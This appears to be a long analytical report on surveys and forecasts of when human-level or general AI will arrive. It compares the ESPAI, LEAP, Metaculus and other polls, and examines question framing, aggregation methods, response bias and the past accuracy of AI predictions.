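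| Survey | Answered | Respondents | What had to exist | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michie | 1972 | 67 computer scientists | Intelligence at the adult human level | About 2022 |
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | 170 people from four groups | Machine able to do most professions as well as a typical human | 2040–2050 |
| ESPAI 2016 | 2016 | 352 authors, two venues | HLMI | 2061 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2019 | 296 authors, two venues | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the median paid worker | 2060 |
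| ESPAI 2022 | 2022 | 738 authors, two venues | HLMI | 2059 |
| ESPAI 2023 | 2023 | 2,778 authors, six venues | HLMI | 2047 |
| ESPAI 2024 | December 2024 | 1,580 authors, six venues | HLMI | 2042 |
| AAAI | Published March 2025 | 475, mostly academics | AGI from scaling current approaches | No date asked; 76% thought it unlikely |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Panel of about 340 | AGI, non-physical work only | 2050, if before 2100 |
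| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Panel of 60 | AGI, non-physical work only | 2047, if before 2100 |

### Forecasters, safety researchers and a news poll

Superforecasters have sometimes given earlier dates than experts, but they expected AGI later than experts did in a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Participants forecast when Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who co-wrote the 2012–13 survey, would affirm that AGI existed. The median forecast among about 30 superforecasters was a 1% chance by 2030 and a 20.5% chance by 2050. Among the experts, only 12 to 15 of whom answered, it was 3% and 45.5%.

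LEAP's figures for 2026 imply that superforecasters now give AGI about a 40% chance by 2047 (80% × 50%), roughly double the chance they gave it by 2050 in the tournament. For experts, the chance is about 40% by 2050, slightly below the tournament's 45.5%. The definitions and most of the experts were different, so this is poor evidence that expert opinion hasn't changed. But it does show that comparing two surveys by the same institute can hide a trend.

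Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter a forecast and change it at any time, has questions on two kinds of AGI. To count as "weakly general AI", a single system has to pass a fairly easy conversation test, a language test and a school mathematics exam, and learn to explore an old video game. The criteria for the "first general AI system" are much harder, and include assembling a complicated model car and holding a two-hour conversation in which judges try to expose the machine.

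In late July 2026, the median forecast was August 2028 for the weak version, from about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the harder one, from about 1,900. The weak version's date had moved later since 2025, even though AI systems had improved a great deal. Metaculus's main AGI date also moved more than two years later during 2025, to November 2033. If that date was for the harder question, as seems likely, forecasters had reversed about half of that shift by July 2026.

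Forecasters can have good reasons to move a date later while AI is improving. They should do so if they expected faster progress, or if they learn that systems are still bad at a specific item on the list, such as assembling the car. The weak version in particular covers a few specific tests, and a system may fail one of them because nobody has tried to pass it.

People who work on the risks of AI tend to give some of the earliest dates, and they revise their estimates quickly in response to events. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), their most extreme fears used to be about a time perhaps a decade away and are now about the next few years. The article names METR's report on Anthropic as the most influential new evidence. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, now thinks an intelligence explosion will probably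 happen in 2027 after all.

In January 2026, however, Kokotajlo had given superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 90% chance by 2195. The same range for his colleague Eli Lifland was 2028 to 2165. Even these forecasters, who are famous for short timelines, saw at least a 10% chance that it would take more than a century. As Mother Jones points out, the safety community is small and its members know each other well, so agreement among ten of them is weaker evidence than agreement among ten strangers.

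The Cybernews poll of October 2026 is more recent than any of the main surveys. Its 103 respondents had published or contributed to papers on AI, but these could be preprints without peer review. According to Playtech, 22.3% thought AGI already existed, another 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five years, which puts the median respondent in the three-to-five-year group. Only 3.9% thought AGI was impossible.

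This poll deserves much less weight than ESPAI. The 22.3% amounts to 23 people. Even if the sample had been random, the true share could easily be anywhere from about 14% to 30%, and a news site's online poll may attract people with strong opinions. Of those who answered, 5.9% said that superintelligence, defined as AI considerably better than the best human experts across a wide range of fields, already existed. Few specialists would agree, so some respondents may have read that definition loosely, and perhaps the definition of AGI too.

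### Where the surveys agree

When surveys have repeated a question in the same way, researchers' estimates have become shorter. Over the four ESPAI rounds, the time remaining until the 50% date for HLMI fell from 45 years to 37, 24 and then 18, a total drop of 27 years. Eight of those years would have passed even if the date had stayed at 2061, and the other 19 reflect a change in what researchers expect. In early 2025, 80,000 Hours found that all five groups it reviewed had shortened their estimates in recent years.

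LEAP has not yet published a second round of answers to its AGI question, but it has repeated a question about how much AI will matter by 2040. The question uses a ten-point scale on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These changes are small, though 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than a point and 11% lowered theirs by more than a point.

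The main exception to the trend is Metaculus, where forecasts moved later in 2025. The dates in the 2012–13 survey were also ten to twenty years earlier than those in the 2016 ESPAI, though differences in respondents and definitions could explain this. Between 2016 and 2022, the ESPAI date for full automation of labour also moved later, from 2138 to 2164, while the HLMI date moved slightly earlier.

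Every survey has found wide disagreement. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half the variation in experts' forecasts came from uncertainty within each person's answer and about half from differences between people. For example, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. But a quarter of the experts put the chance at around 81% or more and another quarter at around 30% or less, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). These experts had access to much the same public information, so collecting more opinions of the same kind would not have settled the question.

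In most of the surveys, researchers also gave a substantial probability to early dates. In 2012–13 the median respondent gave a 10% chance by 2022. In ESPAI, the date given a 10% chance was nine years away in the 2016 survey and four years away in the 2023 survey. The main exception is the 2022 superforecasters, who gave a 1% chance by 2030.

Murphy and colleagues also found that the vast majority of LEAP forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were saying about imminent superintelligence. Those leaders, some safety researchers, and part of the Cybernews sample predict strong AI within two or three years, but no large survey has a median forecast that early.

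### A survey from December 2024

The most recent large survey of researchers' timelines is about two years old. A survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers has appeared since the 2023 ESPAI, but it was mainly about their attitudes, and by AI Impacts' account only 4% of the people invited to take it responded. The people who answered ESPAI in December 2024 had not seen the mathematical results of September 2026 or METR's findings at Anthropic, and we don't know what they would say now.

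The HLMI date moved 17 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and December 2024, or about seven years for each year that passed. That rate is no basis for forecasting AI. It is also a poor guide to what researchers would say later, because a large part of the 17 years came from a single round, just after ChatGPT appeared. If the rate held, researchers in December 2026 would give a date of 2028, and a few weeks later they would say that HLMI had already arrived.

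The respondents of 2024 could not have known which way their forecasts would move next. If they had expected the evidence of the following two years to bring their date forward to 2028, they should have given an earlier date at once, since a good forecast already includes what the forecaster expects to learn. A reader in late 2026 knows what happened in those two years, so it makes sense to treat 2042 as the view of late 2024 and adjust it for the evidence since then. That evidence includes the unexpectedly early results in mathematics and the speed-up at Anthropic, but also the small change in LEAP's answers and the later dates on Metaculus.

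## What a survey's date measures

AI Impacts calculated the 2042 date from answers to more detailed questions, as it did the 2047 date the year before. No respondent had to give either year as an answer, and other reasonable ways of asking and calculating would have moved both dates by decades. Adjusting the 2042 date for later evidence therefore means starting from a year that researchers may not have believed in.

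### From three answers to one year

In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), each of the 1,714 people who answered the HLMI question gave three numbers. Half saw three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimated how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach each one. The other half saw three periods (10, 20 and 40 years) and estimated the chance of HLMI within each. Either way, each person's answers give three points on a graph of probability against time.

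A respondent might give HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within 5 years, a 50% chance within 20 and a 90% chance within 50. The respondent gives no probability for year ten, so AI Impacts fits a gamma curve to the three answers. This is a standard smooth curve that starts at zero and flattens out as it approaches 100%. It fits these answers very well, since a gamma curve that crosses 50% at 20 years can cross 10% at 4.9 years and 90% at 53. The inferred chance of HLMI within ten years is then 24%.

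AI Impacts then averages the heights of all the curves at each year. The published date, 2047, is the year when the average curve crosses 50%. If there were only two respondents, one giving a 90% chance by 2047 and the other 10%, the published date would also be 2047, although neither thinks the chance is near 50%.

The fitted curves can distort what people said. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that a gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can match two of a person's points exactly but usually not the third. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which turns odds of 9 to 1 into several thousand to 1. More than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. But when Adamczewski used more flexible curves that pass through all three points, the combined forecast hardly changed. The wording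 of the questions and the method of averaging affect the forecast far more.

### Years or probabilities

These were the median answers in 2023, before anyone fitted a curve:

| Question | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
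| Chance within 40 years | 50% | not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | not asked | 10% |

People asked when there would be a 50% chance of HLMI typically said in 20 years. If the form of the question made no difference, people asked for the chance of HLMI within 20 years should have said about 50%, but they typically said 30%. Their answers reached 50% only when the question was about 40 years. Respondents were assigned to the two forms at random, so the difference must come from how the question was asked.

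The answers on full automation of labour (FAOL) have the same problem. One group gave a 10% chance of FAOL within 40 years. A straight line between that group's 10% and 50% points implies about a 23% chance within 50 years, but the other group gave 10% for the same period.

Grace and colleagues also ran the whole calculation separately on each half of the HLMI answers. The 50% date was about 2040 (17 years away) for people who gave years and about 2057 (34 years away) for people who gave probabilities. The published date of 2047 falls between these because AI Impacts used the two forms of the question equally often. If it had used only one form, it would have reported a date seven years earlier or ten years later from the same population of researchers.

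The cause of this framing effect is uncertain. People asked for a year may assume that there must be one. A person who doubts that machines will ever replace all workers can answer 0% to one form of the question, but has to invent a year for the other. Some people wrote enormous numbers, and the average time until a 10% chance of FAOL was about 508,000 years. But that can't explain why the median answers differ on HLMI. Perhaps people also hesitate to give a high probability to a specific date, even one they would have suggested themselves.

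The effect distorts comparisons between rounds much less, because AI Impacts uses both forms every time. In 2023 even the later of the two HLMI dates was 34 years away, while the combined date in 2022 had been 37 years away. The survey is therefore better evidence that researchers' timelines shortened than of how long they were.

### Tasks or occupations

The difference between HLMI and FAOL is even larger. In 2023 the 50% dates were 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL, and in the 2024 round they were 2042 and 2098.

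The dates for FAOL and HLMI should nearly coincide. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, then they can do the tasks that make up any occupation. FAOL should therefore come no later than HLMI, and it could come slightly earlier, because some tasks aren't part of anyone's job. A consistent group of forecasters would give FAOL at least as high a probability as HLMI in every year. Yet when Adamczewski repeated the original calculation, the probability of FAOL did not reach 20% until 2051, four years after the probability of HLMI reached 50%.

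Grace and colleagues describe two differences between the questions that might explain the gap. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major negative disruption, so people who answered the FAOL question might have allowed for wars or other disasters. This can't explain much of the gap, since a disaster would need about a 60% chance to lower a 50% probability to 20%.

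The order of the questions is a better explanation. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about midwives or judges will probably give a later date than someone who has only read the words "every task". If this is what happened, the FAOL date may be the more considered of the two dates, because those respondents had looked for hard cases first.

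Respondents may also have confused what machines could do with what people would let them do. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *AI Impacts Survey*, suggested that they might expect people to bar AI from at least one job. Both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", which should have ruled this out, but a researcher hurrying through a questionnaire could still make the mistake. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report written by people who study such surveys, makes it too, stating that FAOL requires "economic deployment" as well as capability.

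Another result from 2023 is closer to the HLMI date. Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. At the same rate, the remaining distance would take a median of 19 more years, compared with 24 for HLMI and 93 for FAOL. But this is only a straight-line projection, and reaching human level in one area should take less time than reaching it in all of them.

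Articles that report a date from the survey usually give only the one for HLMI. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 results and found seven that reported at least one of the two dates. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. Readers of those six would learn that researchers expect machines to outdo people by 2047, but not that other researchers in the same survey put almost the same event in 2116. A sceptic who quoted only the 2116 date would mislead readers just as badly.

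The choice also affects the early dates, which matter most for whether strong AI is a live possibility. The forecast probability reached 10% by 2027 for HLMI but not until 2037 for FAOL, so someone planning for the next five years would draw quite different conclusions from each.

### Combining people who disagree

Adamczewski argues that the two questions are one question in two wordings, and that AI Impacts should publish a single forecast based on both. He combined all the answers, giving the two questions equal weight. For each year he took the median probability instead of the mean, so that half the curves were above the combined forecast and half below it.

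| Answers used | Method | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL | Mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both | Median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The FAOL date in this table is 2110 rather than the published 2116 because it comes from Adamczewski's own run of the original method.

The strangest date, 2843, is so late because some respondents gave FAOL almost no chance for centuries, and the mean cannot reach 80% while many people remain close to zero. The median can, because it passes 80% as soon as half of the curves have. In the early years, a minority who give high probabilities raise the mean but not the median. Compared with the median, the mean therefore reaches low probabilities earlier and high probabilities later.

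Adamczewski has only moderate confidence that pooling the two questions is an improvement, and very low confidence that the pooled median of 2073 is a better estimate than 2047. The pooled date also depends on weighting the questions equally. More than twice as many people answered the HLMI question, so simply combining all the answers would have given an earlier date. If one thermometer in a room shows 10 degrees and another shows 30, the room could be at 20, but more likely one of the thermometers is faulty. Pooling two conflicting dates has the same weakness, although it does stop people from choosing whichever one they prefer.

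Any single date also hides how much people disagree. In the pooled answers, a quarter of respondents gave less than a 1% chance by 2048 and another quarter gave more than 60%. For FAOL by 2080 or 2100, the answers form one large cluster near zero and another near certainty, so an average near the middle describes almost nobody. The published charts can give the opposite impression because they show a narrow band around the average curve, which indicates how precisely the average was estimated. A band wide enough to include 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole chart.

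Some specialists recommend combining forecasts with the geometric mean of odds instead of the mean or the median. For two people, this means converting each probability to odds, multiplying the odds and taking the square root. Suppose one person gives an event a 1% chance and another gives it 10%. The ordinary average is 5.5%. Their odds are 1 to 99 and 1 to 9, and the geometric mean is about 1 to 30, or a probability of 3.2%.

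If the first person's answer changes from 1% to 0.1%, as in Adamczewski's example, that person has become about ten times as sceptical, yet the ordinary average only falls from 5.5% to 5.05%. The geometric mean falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. The ministry whose contingency plan was worthwhile above a 5% chance would buy the plan if it used the ordinary average, but not if it used the geometric mean.

| Two forecasts | Ordinary average | Geometric mean of odds |
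|---|---|---|
| 1% and 10% | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.1% and 10% | 5.05% | 1.0% |

The better method depends on why the sceptic said 0.1%. If the sceptic has strong evidence that the other person lacks, the combined forecast should move a long way towards 0.1%, as the geometric mean does. If the sceptic is overconfident, the ordinary average is safer because it barely responds.

In practice, nobody can use the geometric mean on the ESPAI answers without altering them first, because a single answer of 0% makes the result 0%. At least half of the people asked for the chance of FAOL within ten years answered 0%. Replacing the extreme answers with milder ones solves this, but someone has to choose the replacement values. Adamczewski found that the ordinary average gives roughly the same results as a geometric mean in which answers below 10% are raised to 10% and answers above 90% are lowered to 90%.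 He considers those limits extreme, especially as the survey itself asks people for their 10% and 90% dates.

I think the ordinary average is still the most natural choice for someone deciding whether to prepare. If nine experts give strong AI a 1% chance and the tenth gives it 90%, the median is 1% and the average is 9.9%. A planner who can't tell which of the ten is right should not ignore the tenth. But this defence assumes that the tenth expert gave a considered answer. Some answers to a survey of thousands will be careless, and those affect the average too.

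These choices greatly affect the estimated chance of strong AI within ten years of the 2023 survey. For HLMI, people who gave probabilities had a median of 10% and a mean of 18%, while a gamma curve fitted to the median answers of those who gave years implies 24%. For FAOL, people who gave probabilities had a median of 0% and a mean of 6%. All but one of these figures exceed the ministry's 5% threshold, so the survey gives some support to the claim that strong AI is a live possibility when the decision is about a cheap precaution, but much less support to any precise probability.

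### Who answers

All these calculations use answers from people who chose to take part, 15% of those invited in 2023 and 10% in 2024. Part of that fall may come from how the rates were calculated, since the 2024 rate appears to count addresses that didn't work among those invited. Calculated the same way, the 2023 rate would have been about 14%.

A low response rate biases a survey only if the people who don't respond would have answered differently. In 2023, respondents asked for the chance of HLMI within 20 years gave 35% on average. If the 85% of researchers who didn't respond would have said 25%, the true average was 26.5%. Adding respondents from the same willing minority would not have corrected this error.

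One reader of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) objected that many researchers are not very worried about AI and may not have opened the survey. Grace, who has led all four rounds, answered this kind of criticism in the AI Impacts FAQ. She cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but which would predict only about 10% for a survey sent to more than 20,000 people. The survey's 15% response rate is respectable by that standard, though a normal response rate does not guarantee an unbiased sample.

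Her other evidence is more useful, but much of it concerns the survey's questions about risk. She compared all respondents with those who had given little or no thought to the social impacts of very advanced AI. Both groups had a median of 5% for the chance that AI causes human extinction or something similarly bad. People who have barely thought about the subject are unlikely to have taken the survey out of worry, so worried volunteers do not explain the 5%. This does not show whether people who expect strong AI soon were more likely to respond, because someone can expect it soon without being worried.

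Researchers with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average person invited. AI Impacts found that seniority made little difference to how likely people thought an extremely bad outcome was, but it did not publish the same comparison for dates. Women were also less likely to respond, at 66% of the average rate. Women who responded expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but that finding also concerns the effects of AI rather than its timing.

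Two of the checks apply to dates. The first is the completion rate, which was 95% among people who answered at least one question, so few can have dropped out because they disliked a particular question. Even the most frequently skipped question, which asked how many years it would take to automate the work of AI researchers, got an answer from 90% of those who saw it. Neither figure covers people who never started the survey.

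Second, people who did their undergraduate degree in Asia expected HLMI earlier, but were 84% as likely to respond as the average person invited. Correcting for this would move the date earlier, though probably not by much. If they made up half of the people invited, they would still have made up 42% of those who responded.

Grace makes a good case that people worried about AI did not create the survey's results on risk. The case is weaker for dates. The only measured bias pushes the date later than the true one, and nobody has measured several other possible biases.

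Payments and reminders also can't reach people who were never on the list, and Portfolio suggests that the 2024 list had too few researchers from the leading AI companies. Suppose these researchers should make up 10% of the sample but make up only 3%, and that they give strong AI a 60% chance within ten years while everyone else gives it 20%. Including the missing people would raise the average by about three percentage points. The increase would be much larger only if we also gave their opinions more weight than other people's. ESPAI gives every author equal weight, whether they run a research team or have published a single paper.

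### What share of the panel would agree

A survey figure is misleading if the headline describes a different question from the one respondents answered, even when the survey has a large sample of the right people. This happened in 2025 with the first LEAP results. The Forecasting Research Institute gave its panel three descriptions of AI in 2030, which it called slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any human software engineer, and does years of research in days or weeks.

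The panellists estimated what percentage of the panel would, in December 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The institute then reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario and a 28% chance of the slow one, although the panellists had not been asked for those probabilities.

The share of a panel that an expert expects to choose the rapid scenario is different from the chance she gives rapid progress. Suppose one expert thinks there is a 20% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, she expects 75% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario, and if it doesn't, she still expects 10% to choose it. She therefore estimates the share at 0.2 × 75% + 0.8 × 10%, which is 23%. Another expert is certain that progress will not be rapid, but thinks that 23% of the panel will be easily impressed and say that it was. Both experts answer 23%, although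 the first gives rapid progress a 20% chance and the second gives it none.

The first expert's best answer also depends on how the institute scored forecasts. It penalised them by the square of their error, which makes the expected share of 23% her best answer. If it had used the size of the error instead, she should have answered 10%, the share she thinks most likely. Few people work this out in the middle of a long survey. At least one forecaster on the panel later said he had misunderstood the question, and others may simply have given their probability of rapid progress, so it is unclear what the 23% measures.

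Readers noticed a separate problem with the words "best match". The panellists had only three scenarios to choose from, so someone who expected less progress than the slow scenario described would still have had to choose it. Some critics thought the slow scenario was already very ambitious, since it included robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. Someone who expects AI to do none of this could therefore still forecast that most of the panel will choose "slow".

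The institute accepted the criticism and corrected its report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of LEAP panellists to say the world most closely matches the rapid scenario. Its researchers maintained that the change had little effect on their main findings, which were based on many other questions.

They asked about the panel so that in 2030 the institute could count how many panellists choose each scenario and compare that with each forecast. Asking experts directly for the probability of rapid progress would have been easier to understand but harder to score. The critics suggested asking both questions, so that readers learn what the experts believe and the institute can later check their forecasts.

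## Whether AI experts can forecast strong AI

Even an accurate survey of experts' beliefs helps predict when strong AI will arrive only if those beliefs are well founded. Experts who know how to build AI may not know when it will reach a given level. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies most of today's AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. But the number of US radiologists rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026).

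The number of radiologists doesn't show how well software reads scans, so Hinton may have been more accurate about the technology than about the job. But his advice depended on both, and inventing the methods gave him no special knowledge of hospitals. Most AI researchers have a similar problem when forecasting strong AI. As 80,000 Hours points out, someone can publish papers by specialising in one type of algorithm without being good at judging trends across the whole field.

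### When to trust an expert's judgement

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had long disagreed about experts' intuitions, but in 2009 they agreed on two conditions for trusting such intuitions. The environment must be regular, so that the same signs tend to precede the same outcomes. The expert must also have practised for a long time, with feedback on which judgements were right. A nurse who senses that a premature baby has an infection can meet both conditions, because infections produce similar signs and test results soon confirm or refute the hunch. A stock picker gets plenty of feedback, but can't learn much from it because share prices are too irregular.

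James Shanteau, another psychologist, compared professions in 1992 and found that weather forecasters, livestock judges and chess masters tended to perform well, while parole officers and stockbrokers tended to perform badly. *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) combined the task features from both lines of research. Experts do better when a task repeats, when they can break it into parts, when they agree on what to look at, and when they have objective methods and aids such as formulas. They do worse when conditions keep changing, when they have to predict behaviour rather than things, and when the task leaves little room for error.

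Forecasting next year's score on an AI test has most of the good features, while forecasting strong AI has few of them:

| Feature | Next year's test score | Arrival of strong AI |
|---|---|---|
| Regular environment | Several years of scores to extend | Nothing like it has existed |
| Feedback | Within a year | None until it arrives |
| Repetition | Many tests, every year | Happens once |
| Agreement on what to look at | A published scoring rule | Competing definitions |
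| Breaking the problem down | Computing power and methods have known effects on scores | Some necessary parts may be unknown |

Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish progress by grind, meaning lots of work and money, from progress by insight. People can estimate grind fairly well. Video games, for example, usually come out reasonably close to their announced dates, even though making them takes creativity. But mathematicians rarely try to predict when someone will solve a famous problem. A forecast that extrapolates from spending or computing power therefore also needs an argument that strong AI requires no new insight. About half of the researchers in the Cybernews survey thought AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough.

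### One year ahead

Around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast where several measures of AI would stand at the end of the year. Most had some experience in AI, though usually no more than five years of it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median answers with the results:

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is the human baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
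| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (faults in real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasters were almost exactly right on two tests, too low on two and too high on one, SWE-bench Verified, possibly because that test was flawed. OpenAI audited 138 of its problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had checks that rejected correct solutions. Those problems make up about 16% of the full set of 500, so a model would have struggled to score much above 84% legitimately.

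Their largest misses were on revenue and public concern. Many who explained their revenue forecast had assumed revenue would keep growing two- or threefold a year, but it grew almost fivefold. Epoch AI suggests that one cause was a lack of good data on AI's effects outside the laboratory, as Kahneman and Klein's first condition would lead us to expect.

Even year-ahead forecasts by specialists often fail. The State of AI Report, an annual review that makes about ten predictions for the next year, graded 69 of its own predictions and counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Without a probability for each prediction, we can't say whether a 48% hit rate is good. If the writers chose claims they thought had an even chance, it is about what they should have expected.

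We also can't use the 421 forecasters' results to decide whose timeline to believe. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030. Those who expected it later scored slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Someone who is good at predicting next year's test scores may therefore be no better than anyone else at predicting when strong AI will arrive.

### Predictions since 1965

Herbert Simon was an expert by any ordinary standard. He helped write one of the first AI programs in the 1950s, and he later won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, and a Nobel Prize in economics. In 1965 he predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In 1985 the most successful commercial AI systems were programs like XCON, which could only configure computers.

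Simon wasn't typical of his field, though. In Michie's 1972 survey, about two thirds of the computer scientists thought human-level intelligence would take 50 years or more. People remember early AI researchers as overconfident partly because the boldest made the most quotable predictions.

To look beyond famous cases, Armstrong and Sotala used a collection of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, compiled by researchers at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit concerned with advanced AI. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, using the midpoint if the predictor gave a range. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala took to be from experts, 21 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33. The 15 predictions that had already failed seemed to have put it similarly far ahead.

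They also tested a popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check put its arrival within five years of the predictor's expected death, so they rejected the theory.

Armstrong and Sotala's (2012) most striking conclusion, that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from other people's, was a mistake, as Grace (2016) explained in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*. Their spreadsheet had no column for whether a person was an expert. They separated experts from non-experts using a column for whether a prediction rested on "expert authority", which seems to have meant an expert's unexplained intuition or a non-expert's reliance on experts. As a result, people such as Ray Kurzweil and Rodney Brooks appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016), in a piece of the same title, accepted the correction and noted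 that Grace could find the error only because he and Armstrong had published their data.

Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the kind of person who had made them:

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted it in over 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups do differ, although some are very small. AI researchers were less likely than futurists to give a date 10 to 25 years away, but that doesn't make them more accurate. The correction removes the evidence that expertise doesn't improve forecasts, but it provides no evidence that it does.

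AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* is an edited version of the same collection. AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey summaries and biased entries, and added some missing predictions, leaving 65. Among predictions made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. Surveys of similar people tended to give dates roughly a decade later than the public statements did, presumably because people with surprising views are keener to announce them. All six predictions from before 1980 put AI less than 30 years away, and 30 years was the median for the whole collection. If those early predictors had been no more optimistic than later ones, the chance of this would have been 1.6% (½ to the sixth power).

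The fifteen failed predictions show that some experts were far too optimistic, but not that experts as a group tend to be. Until strong AI exists, a prediction of its date can only be shown wrong if it was too early. We already know that a prediction of 1985 was wrong, for example, but we can't yet check a prediction of 2300.

It isn't always a mistake to keep predicting that strong AI is twenty years away. If strong AI had a 3.4% chance of arriving each year, regardless of what had happened before, the median arrival date would always be about twenty years away. A forecaster who held this view in 1965 should have expected only a one in eight chance that strong AI would not have arrived by 2025. The long wait is therefore evidence against that view, but it doesn't refute it. The more serious problem is that a forecaster who always says twenty years isn't responding to anything that happens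 in AI.

### Milestones and medals

Forecasts of easier goals provide a better test, because they can turn out to be too late as well as too early. In the 2016 ESPAI, 352 researchers estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, written after ChatGPT appeared, Alexander compared the median dates with what had happened and found that six had been too early and six too late. The researchers had expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in 2023, and he judged that it did so that year.

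He then checked the 2022 survey, which asked a similar group the same questions. This time AI reached nine milestones earlier than expected and none later, and eight of the nine dates fell outside the range that the researchers had been 90% sure of. AI had already reached some of these milestones before the survey. For example, a poker program had beaten champions in 2019, but the researchers predicted this for 2027. ChatGPT reached another five milestones three months after the survey, though the median estimates had ranged from four to ten years.

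Alexander's explanation is that many respondents think about how far away a task sounds, rather than about a date. Suppose someone always says that a moderately hard task is seven years away. If AI achieves it in 2023, their forecast from 2016 is exactly right, but their forecast from 2022 is six years too late. Between the two surveys, the predicted date for the typical milestone moved three years later. That is halfway between no change, which we would expect if researchers had kept to their original dates, and six years, which we would expect if they had kept giving the same number of years.

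This makes the success of 2016 look partly like luck. The HLMI answers don't fit the same pattern. Over four surveys, the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18, so those respondents did react to events, though they may have reacted too little. In 2016, researchers expected AI to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals in 2066, and in 2022 they said 2037. If the Navier–Stokes proof holds up, even the revised date was 11 years too late.

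Practised forecasters did worse on some AI questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament brought together 169 people, some of them superforecasters and others specialists in subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. By mid-2025 the institute could score 38 questions, and Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall. They differed on AI. The table shows the probability that each gave to what happened, from the institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

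| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

We can compare the groups using Bayes' rule. The experts gave the olympiad outcome 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters did, so the likelihood ratio is 3.7 in the experts' favour. Multiplying the ratios for all four outcomes gives about 65, which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI better if the outcomes were independent. They weren't, because language models improved faster than most people expected, which raised all the scores and helped to win the medal. If that improvement explains everything in the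 table, the right ratio is nearer 3 than 65.

The same forecasters were too optimistic about green technology. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. So they don't underestimate progress in every technology, and adjusting their forecasts as if they did would have made the climate forecasts worse. On the full set of questions, individual forecasters also did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

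### The grading of AI 2027

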